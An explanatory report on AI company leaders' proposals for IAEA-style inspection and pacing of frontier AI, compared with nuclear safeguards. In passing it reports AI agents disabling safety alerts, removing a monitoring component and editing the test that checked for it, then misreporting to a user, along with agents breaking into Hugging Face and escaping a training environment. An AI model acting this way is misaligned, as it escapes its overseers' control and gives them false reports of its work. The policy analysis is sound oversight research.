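# AI company leaders' calls for IAEA-style inspection of AI development

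## What did OpenAI propose in 2023, and what does the IAEA do?

Since 2023 the heads of several leading AI companies have called for an international body to oversee the most powerful AI projects, with the right to inspect them. They often compare it to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, which promotes civilian nuclear energy and checks that nuclear material is not used in weapons. The best-known early version is OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence*, a blog post of 22 May 2023 by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief executive, president and chief scientist. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than human experts in nearly every field. The three thought it conceivable that within ten years AI would exceed expert skill in most domains and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations of the day. They argued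 that the world could not simply react to events, because they also saw a possible threat to humanity's existence.

Six days earlier, Altman had testified before the US Senate. He asked Congress for a new agency to license the development of large AI models, with safety standards and audits, as Quartz reported that May. According to the transcript, *Senate Hearing 118-037*, Senator Richard Durbin asked what good a US agency would do against AI built abroad. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist testifying alongside Altman, favored an international agency but said he was not the one to work out the diplomacy. Altman then admitted that the idea sounded naive, but he cited the IAEA as a precedent and said the US could set standards that other countries would have to adopt. His reasons were the supply chain for AI chips, the small number of competitive chips, and the power the US has over the companies.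 The post the following week developed this answer into a proposal.

### How IAEA safeguards work

The IAEA calls its system of checks "safeguards". The agency has no general right to enter a country, so it relies on states to grant access by agreement. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, requires each member without nuclear weapons to sign such an agreement. The usual "comprehensive" agreement covers all nuclear material in the state's territory or under its control, according to the IAEA's *Safeguards agreements*.

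The IAEA describes its safeguards cycle in *Safeguards explained*. First, the state declares what nuclear material it holds and where, and submits the design of each facility. For a new plant, it must submit the design before any material arrives. The IAEA then compares these declarations with whatever else it knows about the country, plans the year's inspections, carries them out, and draws a formal conclusion about the state.

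The IAEA's *Verification and other safeguards activities* describes on-site work as "similar to the audit of a bank". An inspector compares the facility's books with the state's reports, then checks that the material is there by counting items, weighing them, measuring their radiation and sending small samples to a laboratory. Inspectors also compare the building with its declared design and take environmental samples, which can reveal undeclared work through traces of separated plutonium, for example. Between visits, seals and cameras preserve what the agency calls "continuity of knowledge". If a seal is broken or the footage has a gap, the next inspector knows to ask questions. Almost 300 measuring systems run unattended, and some transmit data to the agency's headquarters in Vienna.

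These checks overlap because a state could hide the removal of nuclear material from its own stocks in several ways. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) lists some, such as borrowing material from another plant during an inspection or replacing real fuel assemblies with dummies.

The agency also had to decide how much missing material matters and how soon it must notice the loss. It measures the amount in "significant quantities". One significant quantity is roughly the amount with which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive "cannot be excluded". The agency bases the deadline for noticing on the time a state would need to convert the material into metal bomb parts, assuming all the necessary equipment is ready. The amounts and conversion times in the table come from the IAEA's 2022 glossary. The detection targets come from the 2001 edition and apply where the agency has not ruled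 out undeclared activity.

| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts | Target time for detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium, not in used fuel | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | 1 month |
| High-enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235), not in used fuel | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | 1 month |
| Plutonium or high-enriched uranium in used fuel | As above | 1–3 months | 3 months |
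| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

These figures are practical compromises. A month is longer than the week or so needed to turn plutonium metal into bomb parts, so a fully prepared state could in principle finish them before the agency noticed. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, notes that the US Department of Energy uses a figure of 4 kg of plutonium, while the IAEA uses 8 kg. If the IAEA adopted the lower figure, it would have to inspect about twice as often, on a budget Moore calls chronically short.

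A larger weakness in the system's first decades was that inspectors mostly looked where states told them to look. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspection teams uncovered an extensive weapons program in Iraq that annual visits to declared sites had missed almost entirely, according to the Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*. The IAEA's *Additional Protocol* says that safeguards had worked well on declared material but that the agency was "not well-equipped" to find undeclared material. The Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement whose model text dates from 1997, was meant to fix this. States that voluntarily sign it report on every stage of their nuclear industry, from mines to waste, and open more places to inspectors. Of the 182 states with comprehensive agreements in 2024, 137 also had a protocol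 in force, and the IAEA concluded for 75 of those 137 that all nuclear material in the country was in peaceful use.

The treaty does not require the five nuclear-weapon states it recognises (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) to accept safeguards. Each has volunteered a list of facilities from which the IAEA may choose which to inspect. The American list leaves out anything of direct national security significance. More than 250 facilities licensed by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) have appeared on it, and by the NRC's count the IAEA has inspected twelve of those since 1980. This is an awkward precedent for AI, because the leading developers are in the United States and China.

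### The proposal, part by part

Altman, Brockman and Sutskever began by calling for coordination among the leading AI projects and suggested two ways to achieve it. Major governments could set up a joint project that existing efforts would join. Alternatively, developers could agree to limit how much the capability of the most advanced models grows each year, with a new international organisation backing the agreement. They did not suggest a specific limit or a way to measure capability.

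OpenAI's second idea was that the world would "likely" and "eventually" need something like an IAEA for superintelligence, with authority over any project above a threshold of capability or of resources such as compute. Compute is the computing power used to train or run AI, supplied by specialised chips in data centers. Engineers measure the size of a training run by the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, it uses. A compute threshold is a total above which special rules apply. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) gives 10²⁵ FLOP as an example of a training limit and 10²⁰ operations per second as an example of a limit on a computing cluster's speed. A cluster running at that speed would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about 28 hours.

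Regulators favor compute as a measure because a developer can estimate it before training starts, while a model's capabilities show only once the model exists. Governments soon wrote compute thresholds into rules. The EU's AI Act uses 10²⁵ FLOP, and the US executive order of 2023, since revoked, used 10²⁶. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) stresses that both numbers work as a first filter. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, defend the method but discuss the long-standing worry that any fixed number goes out of date. That worry has become more pressing. According to Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ operations, so the American threshold would not have covered them.

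For projects above the threshold, the founders wanted an authority that could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards, restrict deployment and set security requirements. An IAEA safeguards inspector checks whether nuclear material is where the state says it is, but has no say over whether a reactor may run. The body OpenAI described would have a say over whether and how widely a system is deployed, which makes it closer to a licensing authority that also carries out inspections. A model's safety would also be harder to measure than a quantity of nuclear material, which can be weighed.

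The founders wrote one sentence on feasibility, saying that tracking compute and energy use "could go a long way" and gave them "some hope" that the idea was practicable. They did not explain how the tracking would work. Altman's Senate answer suggests part of the reasoning, which is that a small number of advanced chips from a concentrated supply chain is easier to track than software.

The founders were more definite about the order of adoption. Companies would first voluntarily adopt elements of what the agency might one day require, then individual countries would implement the requirements, and the international authority would eventually follow. Nuclear power had developed in the opposite order. As Durbin remarked at the hearing, the US government was involved from the first day. The founders also wanted the agency to limit itself to existential risk and let individual countries decide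 questions such as what an AI may say.

Finally, they wrote that companies and open-source projects should be free to build models below "a significant capability threshold" without licenses or audits. They said the risks of 2023's systems seemed commensurate with those of other internet technologies. This implied that OpenAI's own products would be exempt, including GPT-4, its best model at the time. Quartz noted that it was unclear which models the exemption included, or how it fitted with the licensing Altman had just recommended to Congress.

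### What the founders left open

The founders called their short post "initial thinking", but it leaves open questions that the IAEA's members had to settle. It gives no value for the threshold, so it has no counterpart to the IAEA's 8 kg of plutonium. Nobody could have derived one in the same way in 2023, because physics sets a rough minimum for a bomb, while there is no comparable theory of how much compute makes a model dangerous.

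OpenAI did not name the countries that would have to join the agency it proposed. Stewart (2023) replied to OpenAI that June in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence*, arguing that states act together against a global threat only after they agree that the threat is credible and agree on what it consists of. Nuclear weapons met that condition, but Stewart thought AI did not yet.

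The post contains no penalty for refusal either. The IAEA's Statute at least allows its Board to act when a state breaks its agreement, which can include reporting the state to the UN Security Council, but even that may settle little. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher whom the founders thanked in the post, wrote *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"* (2025) while Israel was bombing Iran. He supported the idea of such an agency but warned that having one would not determine how to respond to a country that rejects the rules.

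OpenAI's founders described an authority over "any effort" above the threshold but gave no method, beyond tracking compute and energy, for finding an effort that its owners had not declared. The IAEA had a similar gap in Iraq, where it missed undeclared nuclear work.

### "Some hope" and a surveillance regime

Toward the end of the post, the founders gave as one reason for building this technology that stopping it would be difficult and risky. They argued that because the cost of building superintelligence falls every year and the number of builders is growing, a halt would take "something like a global surveillance regime, and even that isn't guaranteed to work".

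That seems at odds with the hope they had placed in tracking a few paragraphs earlier. Within two weeks, a commenter called blueberry wrote in the forum thread *Details on how an IAEA-style AI regulator would function?* (freedomandutility, 2023) that OpenAI "basically concedes that it's a fruitless effort". The commenter also asked how anyone could limit training at home once ordinary computers were powerful enough to produce a GPT-4.

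"Fruitless" goes too far, because the two statements concern different tasks, and one can doubt that a ban on superintelligence would work while being hopeful about inspecting the leading projects. A ban would have to stop every capable group in the world, including those that hide, for as long as it lasted. Inspectors would only need to visit a handful of known companies, whose enormous buildings use a lot of electricity. Brundage thinks it may be very feasible to keep track of the ten largest data centers, but much harder to track the top hundred. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), satellite and infrared images, suppliers' records and inspections of suspect buildings could all help to reveal an undeclared cluster, but one that is underwater or otherwise well hidden, and run with strict secrecy, would be hard to detect with these methods.

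The founders' wording weakens the reconciliation. An authority over "any effort" above the threshold has to know that it has found them all, so it needs some of the surveillance they had little hope for. The limit on yearly growth has the same problem, because a single hidden project could break it just as it could break a ban. The founders thought a halt impractical because the cost of development is falling. If it keeps falling, inspection will also get harder, since a project of the same capability will need fewer chips and less electricity each year and so be easier to hide.

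Nuclear inspections can be useful without catching every diversion of material. The sampling plans in the IAEA's 2001 glossary aimed for a 90% chance of detecting a diversion where the agency wanted high assurance, and only 20% where it accepted low assurance. A missed diversion meant roughly one bomb's worth of material. OpenAI's founders feared that a single superintelligence could endanger everyone, and if so, finding nine out of ten hidden AI projects would not be enough.

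## How has OpenAI's position changed since 2023?

Altman has continued to cite the IAEA since 2023, but OpenAI's main international proposal of September 2026 relies on technical standards that each government could adopt or ignore. The company also now wants US agencies and outside assessors to do much of the checking it once wanted an international authority to do.

### From Altman's tour to the India summit

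In May and June 2023 Altman toured capitals in Europe, the Middle East and Asia. In Abu Dhabi he cited the IAEA as an example of the world agreeing on guard rails for a very dangerous technology. A few days later he spoke by video to a conference in Beijing and asked Chinese researchers to help make AI safe. The proposal was at its strongest in this period, when it would have bound every project above a set threshold and been backed by inspection.

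Later proposals from Altman and OpenAI were looser. In a July 2024 *Washington Post* article, Altman named the IAEA as one possible model and ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates internet domain names, as another. He also wanted a US-led coalition of democracies to set the rules, which is hard to combine with an agency that binds everybody. In *AI progress and recommendations*, from November 2025, OpenAI suggested that the leading labs agree among themselves on safety principles, including standards for testing whether they can control their models.

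At the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Altman said that the world might need something like the IAEA to coordinate on AI and respond quickly when circumstances change. His emphasis had moved from inspection and audits to coordination and speed. That April, in *Our principles*, Altman (2026) wrote that he expected periods when OpenAI would need to work with governments, international agencies and rival labs on serious safety problems "before proceeding further with our work". This meant OpenAI might have to delay its work, but Altman described the agencies as partners and gave them no power to require a delay.

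### Standards in place of inspectors

In a public policy agenda published on 3 June 2026, OpenAI (2026) suggested that policymakers begin considering international bodies to "facilitate coordination around frontier AI risks, safeguards, and security incidents". These bodies could monitor advanced AI work by collecting reports, but OpenAI did not propose giving them the power to enter labs or impose binding rules on them.

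The company's proposals for the United States were much firmer. It wanted Congress to require evaluations of the most capable models by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. CAISI would also build a field of independent assessors and track progress toward recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. That same week, OpenAI said it would comply with a voluntary executive order and let the US government review its models before release, as Dent reported in *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release* (2026).

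In *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published on 21 September 2026, OpenAI asked the United States to lead other countries in writing standards for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Constantin reported in *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards* (2026) that the work would run through CAISI and national industry bodies and build on a network of AI safety institutes in Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Japan, Kenya, Korea, Singapore and the UK. China is not on that list. Curi reported in *OpenAI proposes AI standards after U.S., China talks* (2026) that the US and China were discussing a separate arrangement that week, under which each would notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security.

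OpenAI said the standards "would not be licenses, mandatory prerelease review, or approval requirements", and national governments would decide whether and how to write them into law. An international inspector would therefore have no authority over a lab unless that lab's own government granted it. The company had also changed its comparison from nuclear power to aviation and financial stability, where countries share technical standards but keep their authority. Aviation allows more checking than that suggests, because the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency that sets the standards, also audits how well each country's regulator enforces them.

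Constantin lists three areas that the standards could cover:

- **Automated research.** Companies would measure progress toward recursive self-improvement in a common way, including how much of their research AI systems carry out on their own.
- **Human oversight.** The standards would specify which automated research processes should trigger immediate review by a person.
- **Incidents.** Companies would classify, track and report incidents using common severity levels. An OpenAI official told Curi that this should include incidents during testing as well as those in real-world use.

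Two cases from the following month show what an incident report might contain. According to *奥特曼内部讲话曝光* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site Huxiu, OpenAI disclosed on 20 October that its own AI agents had twice weakened its safety monitoring. One agent wrongly applied an instruction not to send Slack messages to security alerts and switched off the automatic notices. The other removed a monitoring component, changed the test that checked for it, and then gave a user an answer that did not match what it had done. OpenAI rated neither incident at its highest severity.

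Satellite images and chip sales records would not have revealed either event to anyone outside OpenAI, nor would they show how much of its research a company has automated. To verify these reports, a government would need people or trusted equipment inside the company. OpenAI's standards therefore create a need for inspection but do not provide for it.

### Altman at the Security Council

On 23 September, two days after the standards proposal, Altman addressed the UN Security Council at its first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Two months earlier, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal test. *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Altman called for common standards for testing capabilities, assessing risks and maintaining human oversight, so that countries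 could compare evidence and verify compliance. He also wanted rapid incident reporting and secure channels between governments, infrastructure operators and technical experts.

Verification was therefore an aim again. Common tests would help because two governments could compare their results, but a government could check another country's companies only with access to their models.

Altman said that no level of catastrophic risk was acceptable, whether people put it at 10% or 0.1%, and that a company should not train a model without a strong case that it would stay under human control. Taken literally, the first statement would end frontier training, since nobody can show that the risk is zero. The second is workable, but it amounts to self-regulation if the company judges its own case. But Altman told the Council that "labs in San Francisco alone" could not make the most important decisions.

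### The three outcomes

In October, Altman brought up the IAEA again at a staff meeting, where he described three ways the development of superintelligence might come under control. Stephanie Palazzolo and Amir Efrati reported his remarks in The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*, relying on two people with knowledge of the meeting. Huxiu recounts the three ways in detail.

Under an IAEA-like regulator, companies would continue their research but submit to international checks once their models passed a capability threshold. Altman left open whether inspectors could enter a lab or delay a release.

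The second possibility was a merger of the leading labs, or a single institution that would do their frontier research and supply models to member countries. Altman called this the "Demis" plan after Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, although Huxiu notes that Hassabis's recent formal proposal is for a standards body.

In the remaining scenario, one company would automate AI research first and become powerful enough to deny its rivals computing power. Altman described this as melting everyone else's GPUs, the chips that run AI. He named the plan after Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, and called it very bad. In 2022, Yudkowsky had used burning all GPUs as an example of how drastic an act might be needed to stop others from building dangerous AI, but said he was not proposing it.

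Altman preferred the regulator and wanted OpenAI to decide within a year which direction to push. He also told staff that OpenAI could not risk falling behind while it waited for companies and governments to coordinate. These positions are compatible, because a company that fears losing ground has good reason to want inspectors who could assure it that its rivals were slowing down too. But they imply that OpenAI's restraint depends on what others do, whereas in 2023 Altman had wanted companies to go first.

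Altman told the Security Council that OpenAI had slowed down unilaterally before and would do so again. OpenAI later wrote that in September it had paused training and testing of its most capable models "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped from its closed training environment. However, a lasting slowdown is harder to justify to investors than a pause after an accident, and it is also when a company would most need to know what its rivals were doing.

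### Limits that rise with proof of safety

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Altman and Brockman published on 30 November 2026, proposed "limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) explains how these would work. The labs would agree on a series of capability thresholds, and a lab would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each one. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and as people's own abilities grew. The first limit should depend on whether people could still monitor what the models do.

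The yearly growth cap from the 2023 post would have let a lab take the next step once the year was over, even if it had solved none of its safety problems. The 2026 plan would make the lab solve them first, but would let a lab with good evidence move on quickly. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, which is better for safety. But it makes compliance harder to check, because an inspector would have to judge whether the safeguards were sufficient as well as measure how capable a model was.

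OpenAI proposed measuring capability with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist had made the case for this eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He argued that most techniques in modern AI harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to predict a very large body of text. He wanted developers to compare their perplexity scores and use them in shared safety standards, and he published OpenAI's scores.

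The calculation is short. A language model reads text in pieces called tokens, each a word or part of one, and gives a probability to every possible next token. Let pᵢ be the probability that it gave to the token that actually came at position i. Over N tokens, the average loss L and the perplexity are:

L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N), perplexity = e^L

A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one eighth has a perplexity of 8, as though it were choosing among eight equally likely options each time. A better model has a lower perplexity.

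Perplexity has an advantage over the compute thresholds governments wrote into law because it falls when a lab finds a more efficient training method, even if the lab uses no more compute. A staff member of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, made this point in a comment quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). Ajeya Cotra, also of METR, called perplexity "a natural metric to track and create limits around".

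This measure has serious weaknesses, though. It reflects only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and misses what later training adds. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that OpenAI's scores barely differ between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although later training greatly improved the models and taught them to reason at length. A limit set in perplexity would have missed nearly all of that progress. Pretraining has been improving again since GPT-5.3, so the measure may suit the current period better. This pattern is uncertain, because OpenAI tested on little text and Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies AI risk, suspects that the shape of the curve is a measurement artifact.

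Comparing companies is harder still. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, so each could compress it to 600 bits. If the first divides the passage into 300 tokens, it needs 2 bits per token and has a perplexity of 2², or 4. If the second divides it into 200 longer tokens, it needs 3 bits per token and has a perplexity of 2³, or 8. Counting bits per character would remove this difference, but the labs would still have to agree on a test text and make sure no model had trained on it.

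Someone would also have to choose the number at which to stop. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes a comment by Yudkowsky that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which score. OpenAI therefore has a possible unit for the threshold it did not specify in 2023, but it still has no value for that threshold.

Constantin notes that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs kept to it, or what would happen to a lab that broke it. Perplexity would be fairly simple to verify, since an outsider with a secret text and access to the model could calculate it. But the outsider would still have to know that this was the company's best model and that no better one was in training elsewhere.

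In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems. The arrangements include a secure on-site workspace, discussions with employees, and rules on conflicts of interest and publication. This resembles inspection more closely than anything in the September standards, but it is a pilot that OpenAI set up for itself, whereas an IAEA inspector's access rests on an agreement with a state.

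### Did OpenAI support distant rules and resist nearer ones?

Critics have accused OpenAI of calling for global regulation while opposing rules that would affect it sooner. On 24 May 2023, two days after the superintelligence post, Altman said in London that OpenAI would try to comply with the European Union's AI Act but might stop operating in the EU if it could not. By the end of that week he said the company had no plans to leave. In June, Billy Perrigo reported in *TIME* that OpenAI had lobbied EU officials to weaken the draft. In a September 2022 paper, the company had argued that general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 were not in themselves "high-risk", a category that carries heavy legal duties.

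OpenAI replied that policymakers had asked for its views, that the draft had changed a lot since then, and that it supported the EU's aim of safe AI. The timing also weakens the simplest version of the charge, since OpenAI wrote the paper eight months before it proposed an IAEA for superintelligence. Still, the two documents are consistent, because in both OpenAI argued for lighter treatment of the kind of model it was selling. In 2023 it reserved the strict rules for systems that did not yet exist.

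The record of the next two years supports the critics more clearly. In August 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of large models, arguing that the federal government should regulate such risks. But in May 2025 Altman told a Senate hearing that requiring government approval before a model's release would be disastrous for American leadership in AI. Two years earlier he had asked senators to create an agency to license large models.

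In September 2026, OpenAI called for mandatory national regulation of the few labs that build the most capable models, in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), written by its chief global affairs officer. The piece urged Congress to act before it adjourned and called for common testing, independent assessment, incident reporting and stronger cybersecurity. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) also lists evaluations that a model would have to pass before deployment.

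Lehane also endorsed four California bills, including one to designate independent organizations that can assess AI risks and another to regulate AI auditors. He admitted that OpenAI had not endorsed some of them before and said it had reconsidered because of the recent jump in AI capabilities. That explanation is reasonable, but the legislature had already passed all four bills and only the governor's decision remained.

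The Euronews headline *OpenAI makes U-turn and calls for binding national AI safety rules* (2026) exaggerates how sudden the change was. In June, OpenAI had already backed mandatory federal evaluations and state safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. It had also said it was the first US company to sign the code of practice under the EU's AI Act. But it wanted a comprehensive federal law to override state laws on the same risks, so it supported the state laws partly as a stopgap.

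The accusation therefore describes OpenAI's conduct up to 2025 better than its position in 2026, when it asked for binding domestic rules and voluntary international standards. Its support for domestic rules does not establish whether it will follow them. Five days after Lehane's post, Forlini's *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of failing to publish risk assessments it had committed to, including one on the danger of losing control of its models.

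## What do Hassabis, Amodei and other leaders ask for?

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, also wants something like the IAEA, but as one of several institutions. In October 2023 he told the *Guardian* that the world should start with an equivalent of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and later build an international "Cern for AI safety". DailyAI's *DeepMind’s CEO draws comparison between AI risks and the climate crisis* quotes him as saying that one day there might also be an equivalent of the IAEA "which actually audits these things". This appears to be the first time he named all three together. He also said that none of these comparisons was "directly applicable" to AI, according to Slashdot's *AI Risk Must Be Treated As Seriously As Climate Crisis* (2023).

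Each institution would need more from governments than the one before. The IPCC reviews published research and reports on it but makes no rules, so countries that distrust each other can still join. CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, depends on its member states to share the cost of its machines. An AI version would have to pool chips, researchers and methods that companies now keep secret. An IAEA-like monitor would need legal powers to enter projects whose owners may object. So far only the IPCC-style panel has real counterparts in AI. About 30 countries have backed the International AI Safety Report, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs, and the UN set up its own scientific panel in 2025.

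In 2023 Hassabis wanted the joint laboratory for safety research, but he has since become more ambitious about it. At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked whether he would support a pause if all the other big AI companies agreed to one. "I think so," he replied, adding that he had always hoped the field would collaborate scientifically as it came close to artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI with all the cognitive abilities of a human. *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) reprints the exchange from a newsletter by the journalist Robert Wright.

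A joint project for the last steps to AGI would remove much of the reason to race, since its members would share the result, but it would do nothing about projects outside it. Hassabis therefore said in early 2025 that such a project would need an IAEA-like partner to watch for unsafe work elsewhere.

### A standards body for finished models

Hassabis's formal proposal is much narrower. On 14 July 2026, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he asked the United States to set up a standards body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organisation that regulates American brokers. Brokers have to join and fund FINRA, and a government agency supervises it. Hassabis wants AI companies to pay most of the new body's costs, because it would have to hire leading researchers and buy a lot of computing power. He said in an interview for Axios' *Google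 DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* that independent experts would hold most of its board seats.

The body would choose a set of benchmarks, and any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as "Frontier-class". At first, labs would voluntarily share such models up to 30 days before release. Working with federal agencies and the US National Labs, the body would test them for dangerous skills in hacking and biology and for signs of deception. The labs would advise on the first tests, but the body would eventually write its own and keep them secret, so that no lab could train a model to pass them. Once the process had been shown to work, a model would have to pass before anyone could deploy it in the US. If the danger grew, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading labs.

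Unlike a compute threshold, benchmarks would identify a dangerous model no matter how little compute its developer had used to train it, but they could not do so before training began.

Rivals including Altman and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, praised Hassabis's idea, according to Peers in *Hassabis’ AI Standards Idea Gets Support*. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wants a stronger regulator. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that he favors a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power from its first day to block a model's release. His essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published that June, had compared the slowness of political institutions to that of a giant walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* that needs a whole day to say hello.

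The government had just used the power both men were describing, but it had no settled procedure for doing so. Weeks earlier, an export-control order had frozen Anthropic's strongest models overnight, and the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release. Hassabis called this "a bit of a wake-up call".

Testing a finished model is much easier than inspecting its development, because the lab hands over the model and the testers need to know nothing else about the company. But they don't learn about models the company keeps for itself. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, so a check before release would have come too late. FINRA goes further by sending examiners to visit brokers and go through their records, but Hassabis did not ask for such visits. The slowdown he mentions would probably require them, because a body that sees only finished models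 cannot tell whether a lab has stopped training the next one.

Inspecting development abroad is even harder because it requires another government's consent. Hassabis wrote that his framework could apply to frontier models from any country, but the only penalty he described was exclusion from the American market. In *AI – Who Must Lead?*, Kellerman pointed out that Hassabis had proposed an entirely American body, and thought he had done so because global cooperation is difficult.

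An obvious objection is that China has no reason to heed such a body. A Chinese lab that sells mainly at home would lose little by ignoring it, and in 2025 the Chinese government proposed its own World AI Cooperation Organization. Restricting market access would also do little to control open models, which anyone can download and run. Hassabis told Axios that within 18 months open models beyond any government's control could have dangerous capabilities. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026), a newsletter published a week after Hassabis's plan, discussed both the plan and Kimi K3, a new model from the Chinese lab Moonshot that Kahn said had shocked the world. Hassabis answers that an American body would be a starting point, and he hopes an international consensus will follow.

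### The employees' petition

Two weeks after Hassabis's post, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Mowshowitz reported in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. The employees wrote that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that nobody could easily predict how much this would speed up progress.

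They asked the US government to back an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, they did not call for a pause, and they argued that no company or country could slow the research alone. They wanted the tools to exist before the world decided whether to use them. This request is more modest than an IAEA for AI, but it deals directly with AI development, which Hassabis's release tests do not.

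The number of signatures later passed 1,300. IFP, a Washington think tank, has since recommended that the US use its AI dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on rapid gains in capability and to prepare ways of verifying them. It also wants countries with national AI institutes to work together on verification technology.

### Amodei's three steps

Amodei (2026) took up the employees' phrase in *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026 and set out a plan. He uses "pacing" to mean giving companies enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators enough time to confirm it, without halting training.

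Amodei had changed his mind for two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer because it was helping to build its successors, and a swarm of agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them, but he argued that an extra year or two of alignment work could now greatly reduce the risk.

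The first step in Amodei's plan is for every frontier company to host embedded evaluators, who are outside experts with lasting, employee-like access. They would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess both its models and how it trains them. He calls this the key step for verifying any promise to slow down.

Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits on the rate of "unchecked" progress. Amodei warns that some of this coordination is legally difficult and would need government support. Antitrust law is presumably the main obstacle, since it restricts agreements between competitors to hold back their products.

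The US and other democracies would seek agreements with authoritarian governments only in the third step, and Amodei warns that compliance would be hard to verify. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* that Amodei would start with agreements in everyone's interest, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wants the US to keep its export controls while it negotiates with China.

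Anything like the IAEA would belong to this last step. The sequence resembles the one in OpenAI's 2023 post, where companies would act first, then countries, then the world. Amodei adds that the steps need not happen strictly in order.

### What the evaluators may see

Anthropic adopted the first step at once. According to Nolan, the evaluators would have the same access as the company's own risk-assessment teams and could publish their findings without Anthropic's editorial control. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that they could observe models during training, follow decisions about building and deploying them, and talk directly to employees. The consulting firm Accenture became the first partner on 18 September. Accenture and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years.

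METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, followed in October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the team's six members work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment.

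Anthropic can require METR to redact sensitive findings, which limits the promise about editorial control. The reason is understandable, since some findings could help malicious actors and others, such as details of compute and training, are commercially sensitive. But a rival or a foreign government would want to see those details before believing that Anthropic had slowed down, and under this arrangement they would have to trust METR's conclusion instead.

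An embedded evaluator could learn far more about a lab than an IAEA inspector learns about a reactor, because the evaluator is there every day and can ask the staff what they are doing. But the evaluator's legal position is much weaker. Anthropic created the access and pays for some of it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, noted that Anthropic was paying Accenture even though the company admitted that pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic also acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

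### What Amodei asks of legislators

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed on 30 November that US law should cover risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and the pace of frontier development generally.

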